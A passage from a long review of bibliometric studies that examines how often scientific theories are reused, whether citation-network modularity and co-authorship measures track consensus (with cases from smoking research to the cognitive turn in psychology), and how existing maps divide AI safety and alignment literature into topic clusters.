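539 and 246 are calculated from the percentages. The 15.33% is a share of the 1,605 articles that used the word, and it corresponds to about 11% of all 2,225 articles. It is easy to misread because the abstract gives it right after a share of all the articles.

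Two coders scored each article independently, and their agreement was modest. They agreed on whether the article named a theory in 78% of cases and on whether it claimed to test one in 74%. Two people who answer mostly "no" will agree often by luck, so McPhetres and colleagues also reported Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

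Kappa was 0.45 for naming and 0.24 for testing. Working backwards from kappa gives a chance agreement of about 66% on testing, so the coders did only eight percentage points better than chance.

The two coders disagreed about whether a theory was tested in roughly 420 articles, far more than the 246 finally classified as "tested". If each coder simply answered yes or no, the published figures imply that both saw a test in about 9% of the 1,605 articles and that at least one did in about 35%. Another reader settled each disagreement to reach the 15.33%, which is therefore best treated as a rough estimate. McPhetres and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the articles, which often leave it unclear whether a theory guided the research or came up afterwards.

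The most cited result comes from a list of all 359 theories that the articles mentioned, compiled under slightly more inclusive rules. The median theory appeared in one article and the mean theory in 1.99, which implies about 714 mentions in all. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, appeared most often, in 27 articles, or just over 1% of the journal's output. Prospect theory, about how people weigh gains and losses, appeared in 21, and attachment theory, about the bonds between children and caregivers, in 17.

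The published "top 10" has 11 entries because of a tie, and together they account for 161 mentions, or 23%. At least three of the 11 (signal detection theory, game theory and item response theory) are general mathematical tools, which psychologists can use without committing to any particular view of the mind.

McPhetres and colleagues conclude that most research in the journal is not driven by theory and cannot be contributing to cumulative theory building. The first claim has some support. They found that 202 articles, or 9% of the total, used "hypothesis" to mean an established theory. Even if none of these had already been counted as naming a theory, the share that did would rise only to about 33%. The journal's 2,000-word limit may also have led authors to leave out some theory, although naming one takes only a few words.

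The data don't fully support the conclusion about cumulative theory. The count covers one journal and doesn't show who proposed the theories or how they were used elsewhere. A theory that appears in only one of these 2,225 articles may have been used hundreds of times in specialist journals, or that article may be the one that proposed it.

### Counts from other literatures

Beller and Bender examined all 2,046 articles that *Frontiers in Psychology* accepted in 2015. Only 170 (8.3%) named a specific theory, a third of the rate in *Psychological Science*. Much of the gap is probably because they read only titles, keywords and abstracts. The 170 articles named 139 theories, 113 of which (81%) appeared in only one article.

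Even the repeated theories were less widespread than they seemed. Of the ten articles that mentioned attachment theory, five were in a single special collection on parenthood. Of the 13 that mentioned probability theory or quantum theory, 12 were in two special collections. So some of the repetition reflects editors bringing together people who already work on the same topic.

*Scoping review identifies significant number of knowledge translation theories, models, and frameworks* (Strifler et al., 2018) covers health research on knowledge translation, the work of getting research findings into practice. It found 596 studies that had used a theory, model or framework to introduce measures against cancer and other chronic diseases. The studies used 159 different theories, models and frameworks, 60% of them in only one study and 87% in five or fewer. The other 13%, about 21 frameworks, would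 account for nearly half of all uses even if every framework used in two to five studies had been used in five. As in the invented example, a few frameworks account for much of the use, and most are rarely used.

The concentration is stronger in behaviour change. Davis and colleagues found that four theories accounted for 174 of the 276 articles they reviewed (63%). The Transtheoretical Model, which describes change as a series of stages, accounted for 91 of those. Another four theories covered 32 articles, which leaves 70 for the other 74 theories if each article belongs to one theory.

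Published figures on theory reuse need checking. A scoping review of how behavioural theories, models and frameworks have been applied to clinical trials covers 96 studies. According to its abstract, it found 23 distinct theories, but according to its results section, 23 theories appeared only once. These cannot both be right, because the three most popular theories appeared 30, 23 and 12 times.

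These health reviews differ from the two psychology counts in how their papers were chosen. McPhetres and colleagues started from everything a journal published, so they could measure how often articles use no theory. Strifler and colleagues included only studies that had used a theory. The percentages of single-use theories in the two kinds of study therefore measure slightly different things.

### When a single use is an outside use

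The lowest figure comes from library and information science. Roy and Mukhopadhyay started with 14,294 records from the Scopus database and narrowed them to 640 articles using software that ranks abstracts by relevance. These articles used 411 theories, only 31 of which (7.5%) appeared more than once.

They also report an average of 1.56 theories per article, but that figure is 640 divided by 411, the number of articles per theory. By their breakdown, only 27 articles used more than one theory, and the average is about 1.1 theories per article.

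The single-use share is 92%, but most of these single uses were probably by people other than the theories' originators. Only 45 of the 411 theories (11%) came from library and information science. The other 366 came from elsewhere, mainly sociology, psychology and management, and a library researcher who applies a theory from sociology is very unlikely to have proposed it.

Roy and Mukhopadhyay cite other counts with similar results. One found that about 70% of the theories in the field's journals came from other disciplines, and another put the share above 70% for Chinese journals. The figures suggest that library researchers rarely build on theories their colleagues have borrowed. Anyone worried about cumulative knowledge could reasonably worry about that rather than the borrowing itself.

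The same search also shows how much a broad definition of "theory" matters. The most common "theory", in 83 articles, was grounded theory, a method for developing theories from interview and field data.

### Following a theory forward from its founding paper

Management researchers have come closest to measuring what happens to a theory after publication. Kacmar and Whitfield (2000) examined the articles that cited papers in the *Academy of Management Review*, which publishes theoretical articles. Cucina and McDaniel report that most of these citing articles did not test the original paper's hypotheses, and that nobody had tested any hypothesis from almost half of the original papers. This is much better evidence of neglect than a count of theory names, because it starts with everything that was proposed and so includes theories that disappeared.

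In *Bridging the Great Divide Between Theoretical and Empirical Management Research*, Edwards, Berry and Kay (2014) compared the propositions in 20 highly cited theoretical articles with the hypotheses in 361 empirical articles that cite them. The vast majority of the propositions never became hypotheses in the citing articles. Cucina and McDaniel describe this study as showing that most theories in the *Academy of Management Review* were never tested, which is a stronger claim. For example, if researchers have tested one of a theory's ten propositions fifty times, the theory has been tested even though 90% of its propositions have not.

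Nursing has the same gap between citing and testing. Dorothea Orem's theory of self-care, which concerns how far people can look after themselves and when they need a nurse, is a foundation of the discipline. Van der Veer Martens reports that three earlier citation studies found that many papers refer to the theory but few test it, and that most of the tests are superficial. The theory would therefore count as a success if judged by mentions alone.

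None of the figures in this section so far separates originators' use of a theory from use by other people. The management studies could do this with little extra work, since both the founding papers and the citing papers list their authors. To answer the question for one journal, a researcher would take every theory it published in a given period and follow each for the same number of years, so that older theories don't have an advantage. The researcher would then code each citing paper as mentioning, testing or extending the theory, and report the results with and without papers that share an author with the founding paper.

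### Theories that many people use but few compare

Researchers have often used theories of consciousness to interpret experiments. *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (2022), by Yaron and colleagues, covers 412 experiments whose authors interpreted the results in light of at least one of four leading theories. The experiments come from 365 articles published between 2001 and 2019, which the team found by searching for the theories' names and following citations to three key papers for each theory.

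ConTraSt started from four leading theories of consciousness, so none of them will look neglected. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a broader search, found 29 theories in 68 articles. ConTraSt cannot show what share of those 29 has been tested by people other than their originators.

*Theory as adversarial collaboration*, Cleeremans's commentary on the database, describes almost no dialogue between the four theories. *Comparing theories of consciousness* (Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues, 2021) surveyed publications on consciousness and found that most dealt with a single theory. Psychology in general looks similar. Of the 170 articles in Beller and Bender's corpus that named a theory, 138 named only one. So a theory can be used hundreds of times by many different people and still face few tests against a rival.

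One response has been for rival camps to run experiments together. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), proponents of the two theories worked with researchers committed to neither, and they agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure. Few tests are this demanding, but if any of the proponents who signed the paper had originated one of the theories, the paper would not count as outside reuse of that theory. The definition depends on who did the work, and a test can be fair without independent authorship.

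Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) report in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* that researchers likewise use most psychological measures, such as questionnaires, only once or twice and show no tendency to settle on shared ones over time. This makes even genuine reuse of a theory by outsiders less informative. If two teams test the same theory with different home-made questionnaires and get different results, it is hard to know whether the theory failed or one of the questionnaires did.

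*Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* (2024) defends the variety of measures, arguing that new ones appear as researchers refine their ideas or study new populations, and that most then quickly drop out of use or stay in use for one purpose. Psychopathy, for example, has many measures because it has many competing theories.

### How skewed should use be?

Most explanations of single-use theories are about incentives. For example, Hambrick, a management scholar, blames top journals for accepting only papers with new theoretical angles. But we should ask how unusual the pattern is before trying to explain it.

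Many things that people choose from a large set have a few very popular members and a long tail. Roughly half of the different words in a long text typically appear only once, and Price estimated that references are concentrated too. Keywords are a closer comparison for theories. In the 2,046 articles from one journal that Beller and Bender studied, 78% of the 7,008 different keywords appeared in only one article, as did 81% of the named theories. The theories were therefore only slightly more idiosyncratic than the keywords, and a long tail of keywords is not usually considered a crisis.

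A simple model shows how much skew to expect in theory use. Herbert Simon published it in 1955 to explain patterns such as word frequencies, and it adapts easily to theories. In the adapted version, each time someone uses a theory, it is a new one with probability α. Otherwise, the person copies a random past use, so a theory with ten past uses is ten times as likely to be copied as a theory with one. All theories in the model are equally good.

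After t uses there are about αt theories. Call the number with exactly one use n₁t. Each new use adds a single-use theory with probability α. It removes one with probability (1 − α)n₁, which is the chance that someone copies a theory that had only one use. In the long run the two balance so that

$$n_1 = \alpha - (1-\alpha)\,n_1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_1 = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

Dividing by α gives the share of theories used only once, 1/(2 − α). The number of different theories divided by the number of uses estimates α. The table applies these formulas to the counts above.

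| Corpus | Different items | Uses | Single-use share | Share expected from copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strifler and colleagues, health frameworks | 159 | at least 596 | 60% | at most 58% |
| Beller and Bender, theories | 139 | 209–216 | 81% | 74–75% |
| Beller and Bender, keywords | 7,008 | 11,842 | 78% | 71% |
| Roy and Mukhopadhyay, theories | 411 | about 706 | 92% | 71% |

For *Psychological Science*, the expected share is about 67%, which is consistent with a median of one article per theory. Use of the health frameworks is almost exactly as skewed as random copying predicts. Theories in *Frontiers in Psychology* exceed the model's prediction by about as much as the keywords do. Only library science is far above the prediction, and it takes most of its theories from other fields.

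Under this model, a figure like 60% or 81% cannot distinguish a field that neglects good theories from one with ordinary habits. Copying at random would still be a bad way to choose theories, because it rewards popularity and ignores evidence. The rate at which new theories appear, α, is probably more informative. In *Psychological Science* there was one theory for every two mentions, and in the health literature one for at least every 3.7 uses.

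Even α depends on the size of the corpus, because small samples contain few repeat uses of a theory. In the invented field, the corpus without founding papers had five theories, two of which (40%) were used only once. A random quarter of the 28 later uses would contain 2.7 theories on average, 1.4 of them used once, so the single-use share would rise to about half. Eleven years of one journal is a small sample of psychology, and its articles range from vision to prejudice. A theory of vision is unlikely to be mentioned again in an article about prejudice.

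### Theories that nobody needs to name

Counts of names also miss the most successful theories, because writers often use them without naming the theory or its originator. Van der Veer Martens found that writers often refer to the OODA loop without mentioning Boyd. Beller and Bender point out that most research in social psychology relies on assumptions about cognitive processing, but very few authors mention the information-processing approach that these come from. To measure the problem, Beller and Bender searched for terms such as "evolution" and "psychoanalysis" that don't contain the word "theory", which raised the number of articles naming a theory only from 170 to 177. But the search could find only theories that authors had mentioned in some form, so we can learn little from it about theories that go completely unmentioned.

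This error affects popular theories most. Suppose that the one big success among the ten invented theories becomes so familiar that only 5 of its 20 outside uses still name it. The measured share of uses by outsiders then falls from 79% to 54% (7 of 13), although the only change is that researchers in the field know the theory better. Tracking citations to the founding paper doesn't solve this, since authors stop citing the paper at about the same point that they stop naming the theory.

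Nearly all these studies lack a baseline, meaning the same count for a field that most people agree is cumulative. Beller and Bender contrast psychology with biology, which covers a similarly wide range of topics but has the theory of evolution to unite them. That contrast is fair as a description of the two sciences' content, but they did not count theories in a biology journal. A count of names in titles and abstracts might well find fewer theories in biology than in psychology, because a biologist who relies on natural selection has little reason to write that the paper applies the theory of evolution. A low count would then not distinguish a field that neglects its theories from one that has completely accepted a theory.

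## Do these measures track whether a field is reaching agreement?

One way to test a measure is to apply it to a field whose history is already known. The theory counts lack this kind of baseline. Scientists once argued about whether smoking causes cancer and then stopped, so a good measure of division should fall at about the time the argument ended. A few teams have run such tests on disputes in medicine and climate science, on new fields of physics and biology, and on psychology. Their measures were more reliable at detecting a change than at showing what had changed.

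### Modularity and settled disputes

Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, drew on the sociologist Bruno Latour's comparison of an accepted scientific claim to a black box that people use without looking inside. They reasoned that early in a dispute, papers form clusters that mostly cite their own members. Once scientists accept the claim, later papers build on the same settled core, and the divisions between clusters matter less to the citation network as a whole. Modularity, which compares the number of links inside clusters with the number expected by chance, should therefore fall.

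The procedure begins with a keyword search, such as words for sunlight combined with words for cancer. For each year, the researcher builds a citation network from the papers of the preceding few years. The window equals the median age of the references in that literature, so it covers roughly the work researchers were drawing on at the time. The researcher clusters each network, computes its modularity, and divides by the logarithm of the number of papers, because modularity depends on network size. The researcher takes a lasting fall to a low level as the sign of consensus, without having to read the papers or judge who is right.

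Shwed and Bearman applied this to six claims that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not, and to two claims then in dispute, that mobile phones cause cancer and that the MMR vaccine causes autism. To check the timing, they compared the curves with expert reports. The comparisons below follow the summary by adams and Light (2015) in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*.

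| Dispute | Expert report | Modularity at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | US Surgeon General's first report, 1964 | Had not yet settled at a low level |
| Climate change | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 1995 | Had just fallen steeply |
| Ultraviolet radiation and cancer | International Agency for Research on Cancer, 1997 | Had just fallen steeply |
| Climate change | IPCC, 2007 | Had been low for years |

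The curves for climate and ultraviolet radiation match the experts' views fairly well. But this is a loose test, because the IPCC publishes a major report every five to seven years, so almost any date would fall near one.

Research on smoking shows the clearest mismatch between modularity and scientific agreement. The Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but modularity showed strong contestation in the 1970s. The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history* says the tobacco industry prolonged the debate by paying for biased but publishable studies. On this account, modularity picked up a real dispute, although the industry had manufactured it. The summary of Shwed's research grant, reproduced on the grants website Grantome, traces the contestation to scientists who were developing a safer cigarette. But someone trying to make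 a safer cigarette has usually accepted that ordinary ones are dangerous. If those papers produced the high modularity, it reflected a new research topic rather than doubt about the old claim.

The adjustment for size can also push the curve down. Modularity cannot exceed 1, so after dividing by the natural logarithm of the number of papers, the highest possible score is 0.22 for 100 papers and 0.11 for 10,000. A literature that grew from 100 papers to 10,000 with a constant modularity of 0.8 would drop from 0.17 to 0.09, even though its divisions were as sharp as before. Growth cannot explain every result, since the smoking score was high in the 1970s after two decades of research. Comparing each year's network with rewired versions of itself would separate the effect of growth from real changes in how divided the field is.

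### Camps or specialties?

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that the clusters in these networks are specialised subfields, not rival camps. In the literature on smoking and cancer, the clusters covered topics such as lung cancer, breast cancer, particular genes and two carcinogens in tobacco smoke. Breast cancer and lung cancer researchers rarely need to cite each other, so a lack of citations between them is not a sign that they disagree.

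They also objected that the method treats critical citations as friendly ones. They adapted modularity so that critical citations push papers apart, and found that even the small share of such citations usual in science changes the clusters a great deal. Their clearest example was a newspaper debate about the integration of minorities in the Netherlands. When they treated every reference as friendly, they found several groups organised by theme, but separating praise from criticism revealed two large camps that mentioned each other often, mostly to disagree. However, 531 of the 849 references that took a side were negative, a far larger share than in any scientific literature.

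Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, replied that their critics had misunderstood what the clusters were for. They also argued that deciding which citations are negative brings back the expert judgment their method was designed to avoid. The second point is fair, and it was stronger in 2012 than it is now that language models can label citations, although those labels still vary with the prompt.

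The first point only partly answers the objection. The method can work even if not every cluster is a camp, as long as the clusters merge when a dispute ends. But a field that has settled its main question often divides into people working on different consequences of the answer, which can keep clusters separate. Shwed and Bearman allow for this with their "spiral" pattern, in which new questions arise quickly but stay tied to a common core, as in climate research. Their other patterns are "cyclical", in which researchers keep returning to an old question, and "flat", in which scientists mainly answer critics from outside, as in research on vaccines and autism.

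HIV research seems to have become more specialised. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* followed articles in two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008 and found that the modularity of their coupling network generally rose. Doctors converged on combination drug treatment during those years, so rising modularity cannot simply mean growing disagreement. The one sharp drop came in the late 1990s, at about the time the journals began to label each article by discipline. Modularity moved more around this editorial change than in response to any discovery.

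In 2013, when the US Supreme Court was considering same-sex marriage, Justice Scalia remarked that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children of same-sex couples fare. In their study of same-sex parenting research, adams and Light applied the method to this question. In a corpus of 19,430 publications, modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell until the mid-1990s and then stayed low. Many of those publications were irrelevant, including twin studies that the search picked up because they compared "same-sex" pairs of siblings. So adams and Light also followed citations outwards from the references in court briefs and a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*, which gave them networks of 523, 1,667 and 2,912 publications. Modularity followed a similar curve in all three, but fell later in the networks closest to the question.

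Modularity does not show what a field has agreed on, so they also read the most-cited tenth of papers from four periods. Results were mixed in the period ending in 1985, but by 2000 the dominant finding was that these children did not differ from others. The method was meant to make this kind of reading unnecessary, but the reading is stronger evidence of consensus than the modularity curve, which mainly helps with the dates.

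### Agreement that is mistaken

A field can agree on a claim that is wrong. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) uses a network of 242 papers and 675 citations to trace the belief that beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, damages muscle in people with a rare muscle disorder. Authors tended not to cite papers that contradicted the belief, papers with no new data repeated it, and some papers cited a hypothesis as if it were fact. A literature like this has no rival clusters, so measuring modularity would reveal no division.

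Supporters of the method can reply that they claim to measure consensus and not truth, and adams and Light make this distinction themselves. Critics of the same-sex parenting research illustrate it well. They mostly accepted that researchers agreed but argued that the agreement was premature, because few studies used samples representative of the population. That is an argument about evidence, and citation links can't settle it. (A later reanalysis of a representative survey supported the consensus.)

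The lowest possible level of division may also not be the best sign that a field has found the truth. Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that outsiders often have better grounds for accepting a theory that most experts accept than one that all of them accept, because a few dissenters suggest that the experts made up their own minds.

### When a field takes shape

Co-authorship shows when scattered teams become a field, a stage that comes before consensus. In a new area, a few laboratories publish separately, so the co-authorship network consists of small, unconnected groups. As people write papers with members of other teams, these groups join up, and at some point one connected group contains most of the authors.

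In 2009, Luís Bettencourt, David Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur looked for the formation of a giant component in eight areas of research. Seven were successful: superstring theory, cosmic strings, cosmological inflation, carbon nanotubes, quantum computing, prions and H5N1 influenza. The eighth was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature, which most physicists rejected soon after its announcement in 1989. Only cold fusion did not develop a giant component.

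They also looked at whether links grow faster than authors, which they described with the formula

$$\text{links} = A \times \text{authors}^{\alpha}$$

where A is a constant and α is the exponent of interest. Suppose a field begins with 10 laboratories of five people, all of whom have written with everyone in their own laboratory. It has 50 authors and 100 links. If it grows by adding 90 more laboratories of the same kind, it has 500 authors and 1,000 links, and α is 1. The largest connected group still has five people, or 1% of the field. If α is 1.2, the number of links rises to about 1,585 instead. Joining all 100 laboratories takes only 99 links, so fewer than a fifth of the extra 585 would be enough if they fell in the right places.

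Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, later treated this as a phase transition, like water freezing, and concluded that every field approaches it in the same way. Their evidence for universality comes from already recognised fields. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) avoided picking only successes by letting an algorithm choose 50 topics from the words in articles. Of these, 22 went through the whole sequence from scattered groups, to a loosely connected cluster, to a dense giant component, and at least one never formed a giant component, so the path is common but not universal. Articles chosen at random did not behave like the real topics, so the pattern is not simply a result of collecting many papers.

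Even if the test works, a giant component shows that people collaborate, and they can collaborate on an idea that turns out to be wrong. Cold fusion is a single failed case, and its network may have stayed scattered because scientists left after losing confidence in the results. If so, the missing giant component reflects a judgment that physicists had already made by other means, and it would not have served as an early warning.

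The measure also ranks mature fields poorly. In Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?*, the giant component held 80% to 90% of authors in most of the databases but less in high-energy theory and computer science. High-energy theory is well established, but its authors write in small teams, which gives them fewer chances to connect.

### The cognitive turn in psychology

Psychology's "cognitive revolution" is a harder test because historians disagree about what happened. In the standard story, behaviourism, which studies observable behaviour and avoids talk of the mind, dominated American experimental psychology in the first half of the twentieth century. Cognitive psychology, which studies mental processes such as memory and attention, then displaced it in the 1960s and 1970s. The new school supposedly attracted the best young researchers and drew heavily on linguistics and computer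 science. Sceptics say cognitive psychologists made up this story to give themselves a shared identity.

In *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology* (2023), Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues tested the story on 332,498 English-language articles published in 529 journals between 1946 and 1990. They split the articles into nine five-year periods and linked authors whom later papers cited together, using association strength to correct for popularity. For each period they mapped the 200, 800, 3,200 and 12,800 most-cited authors, and discarded five of the 36 maps because they included authors with fewer than five citations. They named a cluster behaviourist or cognitivist only after seeing who was in it, so they did not have to classify any paper in advance.

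| Period | Share of citations to behaviourist clusters | Share to cognitivist clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 14–21% | none found |
| 1951–55 | 18–31% | none found |
| 1956–60 | 15–37% | none found |
| 1961–65 | 20–38% | 13–18% |
| 1966–70 | 20–23% | 13–28% |
| 1971–75 | 19–25% | 16–26% |
| 1976–80 | 11–21% | 21–26% |
| 1981–85 | 7–11% | 21–29% |
| 1986–90 | 5–9% | 23–33% |

The ranges cover the different map sizes. The maps broadly match the standard story, with a cognitive cluster that appears in the early 1960s, catches up with behaviourism within about a decade and then overtakes it.

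The details match the standard story less well. In 1946–50, when behaviourism was supposedly dominant, researchers on intelligence and personality received about 35% of citations in the smaller map and behaviourists only 21%. Part of the mismatch arises because the standard story is about experimental psychology, while the map covers all of psychology. In the larger map for those years, behaviourists had 14% of citations and other experimental psychologists had 12%. So behaviourism was probably the leading experimental school, but it was far from dominating the discipline.

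Cognitive psychology also did not initially grow at the expense of behaviourism, whose share held at about a fifth between the early 1960s and the early 1970s. Psychoanalysis's share fell from 15–17% to 5–6% over the same period. The leading cognitive psychologists and behaviourists were about the same age in 1961–65, with medians of 47 and 46.5, but in the next period the medians were 43 and 51.5. Cognitive psychology was also less interdisciplinary than behaviourism. In the late 1980s, 8–10% of its citations went to journals outside psychology, compared with 15–19% for behaviourism.

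The date of the split depends on whose citations one counts. On the map of the 200 most-cited authors, the two schools still share a cluster in 1961–65. But when Engelen and colleagues used only articles by members of the 1956–60 behaviourist cluster, they already found a separate group that included George Miller, Jerome Bruner and Noam Chomsky. Specialists saw a difference some years before the rest of psychology did. Co-citation also lags behind events, so the split probably began earlier than it appears on the maps.

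The maps are good evidence that psychologists changed whom they cited, but weaker evidence that they came to agree. At its peak the cognitive cluster received at most a third of citations, and mental testing was about as large. *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties?* (Spear, 2007) had similarly described cognitive psychology as a growing specialty among others. Earlier studies that found it dominant had counted citations from four leading journals to a few journals chosen to represent each school. They reported raw counts, which were a tiny share of all citations.

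Some of the behaviourists' decline may also have occurred because they published elsewhere, not because they were persuaded. As the general psychology journals turned towards cognitive work, behaviourists relied more on specialist journals and on journals outside psychology. A corpus of psychology journals would miss any work they published elsewhere, so a school that had started publishing outside the field would look the same as one that had lost the argument.

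### One field over time, or several fields at once

A trend within one field is easier to interpret than a comparison between fields, because the subject and many citing habits stay roughly constant. This is less true if citing habits change, as they did in psychology, where the average article in the behaviourist and cognitive clusters cited 12 or 13 works in the early 1960s and about 30 in the late 1980s. Longer reference lists tend to lower the modularity expected by chance, so a field could appear to be converging because its articles cite more works.

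This may affect results such as those in *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, where the modularity of research on journal impact factors fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s. The study interprets the fall as consolidation and notes that an important handbook and textbook appeared at about the same time. This interpretation is plausible, but testing it requires the modularity of rewired networks for the same years. A trend can show that a field became less divided by a fixed measure, but other evidence is needed to show that agreement was the cause.

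Differences in breadth, team size and citing habits also affect comparisons between fields. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, sampled nearly 30,000 papers from 12 disciplines and measured features that earlier work had linked to consensus. Biology mostly fell between physics and the social sciences, as people would expect. But matching the expected order is weak validation if that order is itself uncertain. According to *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, the sociologist Stephen Cole ran experiments in several fields and found no evidence that consensus differs between the "hard" and "soft" sciences. The bibliometric measures may therefore reflect how scientists write and cite rather than how much they agree.

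Single values are the hardest to interpret. *Mapping five decades of high-intensity interval training research (1977–2026)* reports a modularity of 0.137 and concludes that the field is interconnected and has no sharply separate schools. The network consisted of the 50 most-cited references, each cited by at least 126 articles, and 1,218 of the 1,225 possible pairs were linked. Famous works in one field are nearly always cited together in some paper, so this selection made a low value likely. Comparing 0.137 with the 0.543 that Chen and Redner found for physics would therefore provide almost no evidence about which field agrees more.

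### Does fragmentation slow discovery?

The worry behind all these measures is that a divided field learns more slowly. Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015), in *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*, tested this in a simulation where the right answer is known. Simulated scientists hold positions in a space of possible views and move in response to evidence, to colleagues whose views are close enough to influence them, and to noise. They started in one to 15 groups, all at the same distance from the truth. Fragmentation increased the time it took for 75% of them to come within a small distance of the truth.

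The mechanism is believable, since people who listen only to those with similar views lose the chance to be corrected. But in the simulation everyone works on the same question, so separate groups necessarily hold different views about it. In a real field, researchers in different citation clusters often work on different questions, and the model does not apply when they do.

Evidence from real discoveries is less direct. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *The network structure of scientific revolutions*, represented scientific knowledge as a network of Wikipedia articles and the hyperlinks between them. Gaps opened between ideas and later discoveries filled them, rather than the network growing outwards from a core. The discoveries that filled gaps won Nobel prizes more often than others did. This suggests that some separation between ideas is a normal stage of progress. It does not show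 that separation between groups of researchers helps, because one person can connect two ideas that nobody had linked before.

A closely connected field can also be slow to take up new work. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that, as a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on works that are already highly cited. New papers then have less chance of becoming central or displacing older ones. They suggest that readers faced with too many papers turn to the ones everybody knows. Almost everyone in such a field cites the same core works, which lowers modularity and enlarges the giant component, but the set of core works hardly changes.

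## What do existing maps show inside AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm, and alignment research is the part that aims to make them pursue the goals people intend. Since 2020, researchers have mapped this literature about ten times, and nearly every map sorts publications by subject. One map shows who works with whom, based on the co-authors of 200 hand-picked papers. Nobody seems to have published a count of citations between alignment's subfields. The maps are therefore good evidence of which topics have grown, but much weaker evidence of whether people working on those topics use each other's results.

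### The first maps, 2020 to 2022

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, the Web of Science and Google Scholar for eleven topics, from AI ethics to reward hacking (when a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted). They adjusted each query until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant, then counted papers per year up to 2019. Interpretability, the study of how to make a model's workings understandable, accounted for most of the growth in papers. AI policy had almost no papers before 2018.

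The 90% figure doesn't account for papers the queries missed. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249. Common keywords included decision trees (1,017) and fuzzy systems (929), an older technique for reasoning with vague categories. Much of the corpus was probably about explaining the output of ordinary prediction software, which few alignment researchers would count as their field. Juric and colleagues warned that a lot of safety research appeared only in preprints and blogs, which made people more likely to reinvent each other's ideas. That is plausible, but they only counted papers by topic, which can't reveal reinvention.

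In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for clusters on robustness (how systems cope with unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability, and reward learning (having a system infer its goal from people). They used the Map of Science, which divides the scientific literature into clusters by citation links. The map is from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the policy research group at Georgetown University where they worked.

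They started with 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a keyword such as "adversarial example" or "corrigibility". They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by estimating the share of relevant papers in each. These eight held 15,197 papers, with 6,154 in robustness clusters, 5,004 in interpretability and 4,039 in reward learning. One cluster of 4,406 papers was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

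"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which set out technical safety problems for machine learning researchers, was in a ninth cluster, outside these eight. That cluster had 1,268 papers and included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Its most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and Toner and Acharya judged about 41% of it relevant to safety. So around 2021, a founding paper of the field was grouped with general writing about the future of AI rather than with technical work on robustness or reward learning.

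This is only a hint of citation separation. An algorithm that puts each paper in one cluster does this even to a paper cited from all over machine learning. Toner and Acharya did not report how many citations ran between the nine clusters, although CSET's map is based on the strength of such links. They also found that much of the reward learning research aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users. If those researchers rarely cited the alignment literature, that may have been because they were working on a different problem. An update to the Map of Science also replaced all of the clusters before the brief came out.

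### Five clusters of alignment writing

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, mapped the field using texts that included writing citation databases mostly leave out. They collected posts from the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish informally, along with preprints, blogs, books and interview transcripts. Their map covers 2,138 forum posts and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They computed an embedding of each text, divided the embeddings into five clusters, and looked at each cluster's most prolific authors before naming it.

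| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Mostly published on | Share by the five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | Alignment Forum | up to 45% |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want | 670 | Alignment Forum | up to 25% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn inputs into outputs, such as language models | 593 | arXiv | up to 13% |
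| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv | up to 29% |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and institutions | 383 | Alignment Forum | up to 18% |

The last column is calculated from the published author counts, and the shares are upper limits because a joint article counts once for each of its authors. The cluster sizes are also approximate, since they add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of articles from the two sources.

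Theory therefore appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. Some of this division may come from differences in format. Forum posts often had no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs instead, and an informal opening can differ from an abstract even when the subject is the same. They also report a gradual transition between the two sources rather than a gap.

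The map measures text similarity, so it can't show whether forum writers read the preprints or preprint authors read the forums. The author counts give a little evidence of contact. Stuart Armstrong is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, and Paul Christiano in two. At least a few people therefore worked across the boundaries, though Armstrong and Christiano both wrote far more than most.

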